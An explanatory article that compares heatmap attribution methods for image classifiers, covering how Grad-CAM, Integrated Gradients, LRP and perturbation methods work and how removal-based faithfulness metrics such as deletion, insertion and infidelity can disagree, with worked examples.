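# Comparing heatmap explanation methods: faithfulness, sensitivity and stability tests across architectures and datasets

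## What heatmap explanations are and what studies score them on

A heatmap explanation is a set of scores, laid over an image, for how much each pixel or small patch mattered to a classifier's output. Researchers also call it a saliency map or an attribution map, and they call the procedure that computes it an attribution method. Developers use heatmaps to debug image classifiers, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. The many attribution methods often produce different maps for the same image and network. Since the correct map is unknown, researchers compare the methods by experiment, using different criteria for a good map.

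*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, illustrates the difficulty with two different heatmaps for a network's decision to classify a photograph as a bird. If one map is bright over the bird and the other over the branches behind it, the map on the bird looks better. But a network can learn to recognize birds by the branches they sit on, and if this one did, the map on the branches is accurate and the map on the bird is wrong. The network may be sound or flawed and the map accurate or inaccurate, and a viewer who judges by looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four combinations.

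Better experiments cannot settle every disagreement between methods, because two methods can both be right about different questions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a simple example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A function returns the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the inputs go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, credits the whole rise to $x_1$, the smaller input. A method based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and average over every order in which the inputs could change, credits half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further, arguing that asking which map is correct is usually ill-posed because each method builds in its own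 choices, such as what a blank image looks like. They also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical agreement between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means unrelated orderings. Experiments can still answer narrower questions, such as whether covering the bright region lowers the network's score.

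### How the methods compute a map

A network gives class $c$ a score $f_c(x)$ on image $x$. The plain gradient method takes the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel, $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in pixel $i$. The method takes little compute, but it has two well-known defects.

One is noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that the derivatives can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

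$$M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}(x+\varepsilon_k).$$

They saw little further change in the maps beyond about 50 samples.

The other defect is saturation. Take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and $x$ gets no credit for a change that it alone caused. Integrated Gradients avoids this. It starts from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, moves in a straight line to the real image, and adds up the gradients on the way:

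$$M_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores then sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The drawback is that the scores depend on $x'$. With a black reference, a black pixel always scores zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced Expected Gradients, which averages over references drawn from the training images instead of relying on one. Many papers call this method GradientSHAP.

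Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ contributes, which is the argument for using the method. In a deep network the product only approximates the contribution, and a pixel with value zero always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background if zero encodes black.

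Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back from the output through the network, one layer at a time. At each layer, a rule meant to keep the total constant divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it. The rules depend on the type of layer, so LRP is a family of methods.

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the score the network gives to what remains visible. LIME divides the image into small connected regions, switches off random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's score from which regions are on. The linear model's coefficients become the heatmap. These methods can be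 slow. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and measured 11 seconds per image for occlusion and about 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM, a method that works from the network's internal features.

### Why a method may fit one architecture and not another

Grad-CAM was designed around the structure of convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so each value in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood, and deeper layers combine neighbourhoods into larger ones. The last such layer holds a stack of coarse grids, the feature maps $A^k$, in which position still corresponds to position in the image. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of these grids. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient and adds them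 up:

$$M(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in a grid. The result is often only 7 by 7 cells, which software stretches to the size of the image; hence the smooth blobs typical of the method. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a separate weight for each position, computed from second and third derivatives.

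A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector, called a token. ViT-B/16, the usual reference model, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. In the self-attention layers, every token receives a weighted average of information from all the others, with weights that the network computes anew for each image. An additional class token collects information in the same way, and the network computes the class score from that token alone.

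The patch tokens that leave the last layer have no effect on the class score, so their gradient is zero and a Grad-CAM map computed there is blank. Nishankar and colleagues use the customary workaround of taking the tokens as they enter the last block and rearranging them into grids. This produces a map, but unlike in ResNet-50, the class score is not a simple weighted sum of those grids.

Attention rollout has the opposite limitation, because it needs attention matrices and convolutional networks have none. It multiplies the matrices of successive layers, $R_L = \tfrac12(A_L + I)R_{L-1}$, where $A_L$ holds the attention weights of layer $L$ and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token that skips the attention step. The class token's row of the final matrix becomes the heatmap. Rollout is also undefined for many newer transformers, such as the Swin Transformer, which restricts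 attention to local windows and has no class token. The formula does not depend on the class $c$, so rollout gives the same map for "bird" as for "branch".

LRP falls in between, since it works on a transformer only if someone has written rules for the attention step. One such set of rules, AttnLRP, covers standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues reported no AttnLRP results for the six other transformers they tested, because they would have had to use generic rules. Because of such gaps, an average over architectures may cover different networks for different methods.

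### What the scores measure

Most comparisons score maps on faithfulness, stability and complexity, and many add localization.

Faithfulness is how accurately a heatmap reflects what the network's output depends on. Studies usually test it by removing parts of the image and recording how the network's score changes. Stability, which many papers call robustness, is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly. The two are independent, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but would not show what the output depends on.

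Complexity is how widely a map spreads its scores. Most authors treat a map concentrated on few pixels as easier to understand. The usual formulas treat each pixel separately, so they don't measure whether bright pixels lie together. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* that Grad-CAM's compact blobs therefore score as more complex than scattered bright points, although a person sees the blobs as simpler. Nishankar and colleagues add that a map's native resolution also affects its score, and they do not treat complexity as a measure of quality.

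Localization is the extent to which a heatmap's highest scores fall on the labelled object. The oldest version, the Pointing Game, checks only whether the single brightest pixel lies on the object or inside a box around it. It is easy to compute but also easy to misread. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also marks part of the leaf. If the network did use the leaf, a localization score penalizes an accurate map. The score is closer to what Dembinsky and colleagues call plausibility, the match between a map and human expectations, which they distinguish from faithfulness. Their review also uses "fidelity" for faithfulness, "continuity" for stability and "parsimony" for low complexity. It covers 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, which the reviewers sorted into 41 groups.

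"Sensitivity" is the most confusing of these terms because it has three technical uses in this literature, and a high value is bad in one and good in another.

- Sensitivity to the input is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. It is the reverse of stability, so a low value is good. The common metric "max-sensitivity" belongs here.
- Sensitivity to the model's weights is how much the map changes when an experimenter replaces the learned weights with random ones. Here a low value is a warning, since a map that stays the same cannot depend much on what the network learned.
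- The axiom called Sensitivity is a mathematical requirement that a method either meets or fails. In part (a), Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input and its reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. In part (b), a feature on which the function does not depend must get zero. The plain gradient breaks part (a), as the saturation example shows.

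Smilkov and colleagues also use "sensitivity map" as a general name for heatmaps, which has nothing to do with how any of them score.

### From a map to a ranking

A comparison begins with a choice of networks, images and target class. The target may be the class the network predicted or the one on the label, which differ whenever the network is wrong. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, explain the predicted class on a fixed set of 1,000 images. Researchers also choose whether to explain the raw class score, called the logit, or the probability the network computes from all the logits. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested both on networks they had trained to react to a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels should score high. Grad-CAM and the related method FullGrad tended to do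 better on probabilities, while methods similar to Integrated Gradients tended to do better on logits. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

Next comes normalization, since one method's scores may run into the thousands and another's stay below 0.01. The most common formula, which *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) writes out, is min-max scaling: subtract the map's lowest score from every score and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead takes absolute values and divides by the largest. *AttributionLab* (2023) keeps the signs, and scales positive scores by the largest positive one and negative scores by the size of the most negative one. Applied to three invented patches, the formulas give this:

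| Patch | Raw score | Min-max | Absolute value, divided by largest | Signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Patch A is the least important part of the image in one column and the most important in another because taking absolute values changes the order of the patches. Scaling the values by subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive number does not change the order.

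Taking the absolute value discards the sign of each pixel's score, and how much that matters depends on the method. For a plain gradient, a negative sign means only that brightening the pixel would lower the class score. A ball can matter equally in two pictures but, as Smilkov and colleagues note, give negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. For Integrated Gradients, a negative score means that the pixel lowered the class score compared with the reference, so dropping the sign makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it. A removal test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels first would then delete some that had been lowering the class score. The class score would fall less than it should, and the method would look less faithful than it is.

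Yang and colleagues' measurements fit this account fairly well. Absolute values helped all three gradient-type methods on all three datasets, made almost no difference to Grad-CAM, and helped the Integrated Gradients type less consistently, so they used absolute values only for the gradient type. Nishankar and colleagues apply absolute values and then min-max scaling to every method so that none gets special treatment, but a uniform rule can still favour some methods.

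The sign of the scores also matters when the metric itself adds them up. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) measures localization as the share of absolute score that falls inside the correct region, while *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) counts only positive scores. If the correct region were patch A in the table, the raw scores would give a localization of 0.62 using absolute scores and 0 using only positive ones.

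The last step is to rank the methods by their metric scores. Klein and colleagues argue for ranks because the raw scores have no meaning on their own and are often very skewed. For each metric, they take each method's median score on every combination of network and dataset, average those medians, and rank the methods by the average. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so the first and second methods may be practically tied.

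To compare two rankings, studies mostly use Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ methods without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0. The same formula can compare two heatmaps, with pixels in place of methods. When it compares methods, the number of methods matters a good deal. If one of five methods drops from first place to last and the other four keep their order, $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0. With thirteen methods the same drop leaves it at 0.57.

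## Faithfulness measured by removing parts of the image

If a heatmap correctly identifies the parts of an image that a network relied on, overwriting those parts should lower the class score quickly, and overwriting the rest should barely change it. Removal tests measure how well a heatmap meets this expectation. They need no labelled objects or human judges, and researchers use them more or less by default. The tests differ in what they remove, the order in which they remove it, and how they compare the result with the map.

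### Pixel flipping and region perturbation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ran an early version of the test on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. They encoded white as −1 and black as 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped it between black and white. They then computed LRP heatmaps for the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set. The average prediction for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but very slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

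Some of the high-scoring pixels were blank, because the empty space on the left of a three is part of what distinguishes it from an eight. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a three turned it into an eight. A localization score would have counted the blank pixels as errors, so Bach and colleagues chose not to judge the maps by the outline of the digit. They also recognized that photographs would be harder to test. Flipping works on digits because nearly every pixel is either black or white, but in a photograph, a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

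Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, carried the test over to photographs. Their procedure, region perturbation, uses the heatmap to put the regions of the image in order, $r_1, r_2, \dots$, from most to least relevant, and then overwrites them one after another:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big),$$

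where $g$ replaces the contents of region $r_k$ and leaves everything else alone. The metric is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f_c\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f_c\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle.$$

Here $L$ is the number of regions removed, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. AOPC is the average fall in the class score over all steps, and a higher value is better.

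Samek and colleagues compared a random ordering with three methods: LRP; deconvolution, which sends a signal backward through the network and discards its negative parts at each layer; and the size of the plain gradient, which they called sensitivity. They used 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012 (the ImageNet collection of object photographs) and two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places. One convolutional network classified the objects and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. They filled regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness.

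LRP came first on all three datasets, deconvolution second and the gradient last. The gradient did worse than a random ordering on SUN397, although with the same network on MIT Places it began clearly better than random. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the network not having been trained on SUN397 images, reasoning that its derivatives are less dependable in parts of image space where it had no training. They also acknowledged that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem, since it describes the effect of a tiny change in a particular direction, while the test makes a large change in an arbitrary one.

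This ranking is now mostly of historical interest. It covers three methods and two convolutional networks of the period, and all five authors had also helped to create LRP. They answered the obvious suspicion of bias by saying that region perturbation does not depend on LRP's conservation rule. This is true, but they still chose the fill and region size. Two of their side results matter more for later comparisons. The gap between the methods and the random ordering was much smaller for scenes than for objects, because a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere, so even a random order soon removes some of it. AOPC was also correlated with accuracy as one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. An AOPC value therefore depends on the dataset and on how well the network has learned, as well as on the heatmap.

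### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common removal metrics today come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, the paper that introduced the random-masking method of the same name. For deletion, they remove pixels in order of importance until none are left, and plot the probability of the class against the fraction removed. For insertion, they begin with an image that contains almost no information and restore the original pixels in the same order. The scores are the areas under the two curves. In the notation of Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, slightly simplified, they are

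$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}}\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. In $x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}$ a reference image replaces the $k$ most important pixels, and in $x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}}$ it replaces all the others. A good map should make the probability collapse early in deletion and recover early in insertion, so a low deletion area and a high insertion area are better.

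Petsiuk and colleagues tested four methods on the ImageNet validation images with two convolutional networks:

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The order of the methods is the same in every column. However, RISE has an advantage because both metrics score a map using masked images, and RISE also computes its maps from masked images. Raw scores can also mislead when compared across networks. Insertion scores are better for ResNet-50, the stronger classifier, but every deletion score is better for VGG16, contrary to Petsiuk and colleagues' remark that the values are better for ResNet-50. A likely reason is that a less confident network starts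 from a lower probability, which leaves less area under the deletion curve regardless of the map.

Deletion and insertion both use only the order of the pixels' scores. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 for three pixels give the same result as 3, 2 and 1. Schinagl and colleagues take advantage of this by replacing the sorting step with a smooth approximation and training a second network to produce maps that optimize the two metrics directly. A good score for such a method shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score for a method that was not trained on the metrics.

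Instead of inserting pixels, some researchers delete them, starting with the least important. With the same fill value, the two procedures produce the same images in reverse order. Restoring the top 50 of 196 patches, for example, gives the same image as removing the bottom 146, so the insertion curve is the least-important-first deletion curve read backward. Su and Luo (2026) combine both deletion orders in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. They set the 196 patches of ViT-B/16 to zero one at a time and report the area under the curve for least-important-first minus the area for most-important-first, so higher is better. On ImageNet their own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382 and the next best, AG-CAM, scored 0.369. BiCAM's lead came from the least-important-first order, where it scored 0.548 against AG-CAM's 0.530. AG-CAM was slightly better when the most important patches were removed first (0.161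 against 0.165, where lower is better).

Insertion and deletion often favor different methods. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, while LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, tied for the best deletion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes the difference to how widely a map spreads its scores. Insertion starts from an arbitrary image, such as a black one, and a map with widely spread scores restores useful secondary detail early on. A sharp map does better on deletion, where removing a few well-chosen pixels can greatly lower the model's score. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) also prefers deletion, adding that the first few steps largely determine both scores. The argument is reasonable, but both papers have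 an interest in preferring deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that its own method dominates on deletion and RISE on insertion, and in *Look at the Variance!* RISE beats the proposed method on insertion by a wide margin.

### Comparing the scores with the drops

Deletion and insertion use only the order in which a map ranks the patches, so they can't detect a map that ranks them correctly but gets their scores badly wrong. Another group of metrics compares the map's scores with the measured drops in the model's output when patches are removed.

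The simplest is single-deletion correlation, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018 under the name "faithfulness". The experimenter removes one pixel or patch $i$, records the drop $\Delta_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$, puts it back and moves on to the next. The metric is the correlation between the map's scores and the drops,

$$F = \mathrm{corr}_i\,(M_i, \Delta_i),$$

and higher is better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes account of amounts; a rank correlation would use only the order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied the metric to individual pixels of CIFAR-10 images and found averages close to zero for every method they tried. That may say little about the methods. One pixel is 0.1% of such an image, and a network that loses it can usually get the same information from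 the pixels next to it.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, remove several parts at once. Their metric, which many researchers now call Faithfulness Correlation, fixes a number of parts $|S|$, draws random sets $S$ of that size, and correlates the sum of the map's scores in each set with the drop from removing the whole set:

$$F_{|S|} = \mathrm{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} M_i,\; f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S})\Big).$$

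Higher is again better. With $|S|=1$ and every part included, this measure is single-deletion correlation. Larger sets are too numerous to test in full. For example, there are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose 10 patches out of 196. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a random sample and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

A correlation does not change if someone doubles every score in the map. Infidelity does, because it measures the size of the error. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

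$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(M^{\top} I - [\,f_c(x) - f_c(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

The experimenter subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the image. $M^{\top}I$ is the drop predicted from the map, the term in square brackets is the actual drop, and the metric is the average squared difference between them. Lower is better. If the inputs are patches that are either present (1) or absent (0), $I$ has a 1 for each patch removed and $M^{\top}I$ is the sum of the removed patches' scores. For raw pixel values, a score in this formula is a change per unit of brightness. Scores from methods such as Integrated Gradients are already multiplied by the pixel's distance from the reference, so that factor needs to be divided out.

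The result depends heavily on the distribution of $I$, so the choice of perturbation can determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods are optimal for infidelity, each under a particular kind of perturbation. For example, if the only perturbation is to remove every patch at once, any map whose scores add up to the total drop gets a perfect infidelity of zero, even if the scores are spread randomly across the patches.

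### An example with four patches

A small invented case shows how the metrics come apart. An image has four patches, and the network's score for the class is

$$6\max(a,b) + 2c,$$

where each letter is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is not. Patches A and B are redundant, like two headlights either of which would convince the network that it is looking at a car. Patch C adds a little and D does nothing. The whole image scores 8, and an image with no patches scores 0.

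Suppose three methods rank the patches in the orders ABCD, ACBD and CABD. Each removal covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and straight lines join the points on each curve. The area under a curve is then the sum of its points' heights, with the first and last halved, divided by four.

| Order | Score during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Score during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
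|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 8, 8, 2, 0, 0 | (4+8+2+0+0)/4 = **3.5** | 0, 6, 6, 8, 8 | (0+6+6+8+4)/4 = 6.0 |
| ACBD | 8, 8, 6, 0, 0 | (4+8+6+0+0)/4 = 4.5 | 0, 6, 8, 8, 8 | (0+6+8+8+4)/4 = **6.5** |
| CABD | 8, 6, 6, 0, 0 | (4+6+6+0+0)/4 = 4.0 | 0, 2, 8, 8, 8 | (0+2+8+8+4)/4 = 5.5 |

For single-deletion correlation, remove each patch alone. Without A, B still supplies the 6, so the drop is 0, and the same goes for B. Removing C costs 2 and removing D costs nothing. C therefore has rank 1, and the other three share the average of ranks 2, 3 and 4, which is 3. With ties, Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. If $r_i$ is a patch's rank in the map and $s_i$ its rank by drop, both averaging 2.5, then

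$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-2.5)(s_i-2.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-2.5)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-2.5)^2}} = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-2.5)(s_i-2.5)}{\sqrt{5\times 3}}.$$

Taking the patches in the order A, B, C, D, the numerators are:

- ABCD: −0.75 − 0.25 − 0.75 + 0.75 = −1, so $\rho = -1/\sqrt{15} \approx -0.26$.
- ACBD: −0.75 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1, so $\rho \approx 0.26$.
- CABD: −0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, so $\rho \approx 0.77$.

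Each metric has a different winner, which no other order of the four patches would beat on that metric. ABCD wins on deletion because removing both redundant patches first lowers the score fastest. ACBD wins on insertion because B adds nothing once A is in place, so C should come next. Single deletion gives A and B zero importance, since removing either one alone does not lower the score. The order CDAB would get the same 0.77 on single deletion, even though it ranks the useless patch D above both headlights.

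The redundancy causes all of this. If the score were $3a + 3b + 2c$, each patch would contribute the same amount regardless of which others were present, and ABCD would come out best on all three metrics. Real networks have many such overlaps, because objects tend to have repeated parts, such as eyes or wheels, and one is often enough to identify the object.

Metrics that use the amounts disagree as well. Take two maps of the same image. One holds the Shapley values, which split the 6 evenly and give A, B, C and D the scores (3, 3, 2, 0). The other holds the single-patch drops, (0, 0, 2, 0). Removing the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD lowers the class score by 6, 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2. The Shapley map predicts 6, 5, 3, 5, 3 and 2, and the drop map predicts 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2. Carrying out the same calculation for single patches and for triples gives the following:

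| Patches removed at once | Faithfulness Correlation, Shapley map | Faithfulness Correlation, drop map | Infidelity, Shapley map | Infidelity, drop map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.94 | −0.33 | 4.5 | 18 |

Removing two patches at a time instead of one reverses which map scores better on Faithfulness Correlation. The two maps tie on Infidelity for these pairs because their squared errors both add up to 36: the Shapley map is off by 3 on four of the six pairs, and the drop map is off by 6 on one.

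Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The last two are simpler metrics from work on text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the network's output after removing the parts ranked most important, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything except those parts, and lower is better. They are roughly single points on the deletion and insertion curves. In the four-patch image, removing the top two patches lowers the output by 6 for ABCD and 2 for ACBD, so comprehensiveness favours ABCD. Keeping only those two lowers it by 2 for ABCD and not at all for ACBD, so sufficiency favours ACBD. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open and that the purpose of an explanation has to settle them. That seems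 right for this example, since deletion tests which parts the network needs and insertion tests which parts are enough for its prediction. A later section uses a large benchmark to examine how often the metrics disagree on real images.

### Choices that change a score

Two studies can report a deletion score for the same method, network and images and still have measured different things.

**Fill value.** Petsiuk and colleagues replace missing pixels with a constant in the deletion test, because a good classifier can infer the detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the shape of the restored region can itself mislead the network, which may take an oval patch for a balloon. They add that the blurred start gives every method a higher insertion score, so scores from blurred and black canvases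 are not comparable. The instruction "set to zero" is also ambiguous, because many networks receive images with the dataset's average colour subtracted, and zero then means that average rather than black.

Tomsett and colleagues tested how much the fill colour affects the ranking of methods, using one small convolutional network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. When they replaced pixels with the dataset's mean colour, most important first, Input×Gradient ranked highest. When they used random colours, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, ranked highest. The plain gradient tied with deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, under the mean fill and ranked above it under the random fill. The rankings differ partly because painting an edge in the mean colour changes its contrast but leaves a visible line, which preserves much of the information.

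**Patch size.** Samek and colleagues removed squares of 81 pixels, Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels from much smaller images, and Su and Luo removed patches of 256 pixels. Tomsett and colleagues avoided regions because choosing a region size means assuming something about how large the relevant features are. But masking pixels independently can change a network's output a good deal through slight changes in pixel values, as Petsiuk and colleagues note when explaining how RISE builds its masks. Patch size also matters when patches are redundant. If A and B in the example are neighbours and the patches are made twice as large, one removal takes out both. The score then becomes a plain sum, and deletion, insertion and single-deletion correlation all rank the large patch first.

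In an experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, removing the least important pixels first, instead of the most important, nearly reversed the ranking of the methods. The best scores went to deep Taylor decomposition and an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in an image without using the network. DeepSHAP came third and Input×Gradient last. The edge detector does well because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and overwriting those with the mean colour removes very little. DeepSHAP and Input×Gradient produce negative scores, so their "least important" pixels are the most negative ones, not those closest to zero, and removing them can have a large effect. Both methods did worse than a random order over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was less confident.

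*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies remove every pixel, while others stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Stopping early focuses the test on the parts of the map that a person would notice, but it can change which removal order scores best. In the four-patch image, a deletion test that stops after one patch favours CABD, which has lowered the score to 6 while the other two orders are still at 8.

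**Logit or probability.** A probability depends on the competing classes and flattens out near 0 and 1, so the same loss of evidence can produce a large drop or almost none. Suppose the score in the example is a logit and there is one other class, whose logit stays at 7. The class probability is then $1/(1+e^{7-v})$ for a score of $v$, and scores of 8, 6, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.731, 0.269, 0.007 and 0.001. With the same network and maps, the deletion areas are now 0.28 for ABCD, 0.34 for ACBD and 0.23 for CABD. CABD now scores best because the class led by only one logit, so removing the minor patch C is enough to change the prediction.

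### When the altered image is the problem

The main objection to all of these removal metrics is that the score may fall either because the network has lost evidence or because it is responding unpredictably to a strange image. The network learned from ordinary photographs, and a photograph with grey squares or scattered random pixels is unlike any of them. Researchers call this difference between the altered images and the training images distribution shift.

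To see what goes wrong, let $\bar f_S$ be the average class score over all natural images that match $x$ everywhere outside the removed region $S$. The measured drop then splits into two parts:

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S}) = \underbrace{\big[f_c(x) - \bar f_S\big]}_{\text{lost evidence}} + \underbrace{\big[\bar f_S - f_c(x_{\setminus S})\big]}_{\text{effect of the fill}}.$$

A faithful map should predict the first part, but the experiment measures only the sum. Nobody can compute $\bar f_S$ exactly, because that would require knowing every natural way to complete the image.

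The score change caused by removal artifacts would not affect the ranking of methods if it were the same for all of them, but it depends on the shape of the removed region. Deleting the top pixels of a noisy gradient map leaves many small, sharp edges across the image, while deleting the top of a Grad-CAM map leaves one smooth-edged hole. If the small edges disrupt the network's prediction, the gradient map gets a better deletion score for reasons unrelated to what the network used. Samek and colleagues subtracted the result for a random order, but this corrects the problem only partly, because removing pixels in a random order also produces its own pattern of holes.

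Altered images can also contain new evidence, as the oval "balloon" does. Flipping pixels in MNIST turned threes into eights, and the score for "three" fell partly because the picture now showed another digit. Tomsett and colleagues wrote in 2019 that one could not know in advance which fill would keep an image close to the training data. Later work has tried more natural fills and has retrained or fine-tuned networks on altered images.

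The tests measure how the network responds when part of an image is replaced with a grey square, which can be useful in itself. If a hospital's scanner sometimes produced images with missing blocks, a developer would want to know which blocks mattered most. More often, though, the question is why the network classified an intact photograph as it did. A fall in the score on a damaged copy is indirect evidence about that, and its strength depends on how the network responds to damage in general.

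## Correcting for unnatural images: filling, retraining and fine-tuning

Distribution shift can distort removal tests. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training networks on images with missing parts or by altering images so slightly that they still look natural, but both methods also change what the test measures.

### Retraining on the altered images

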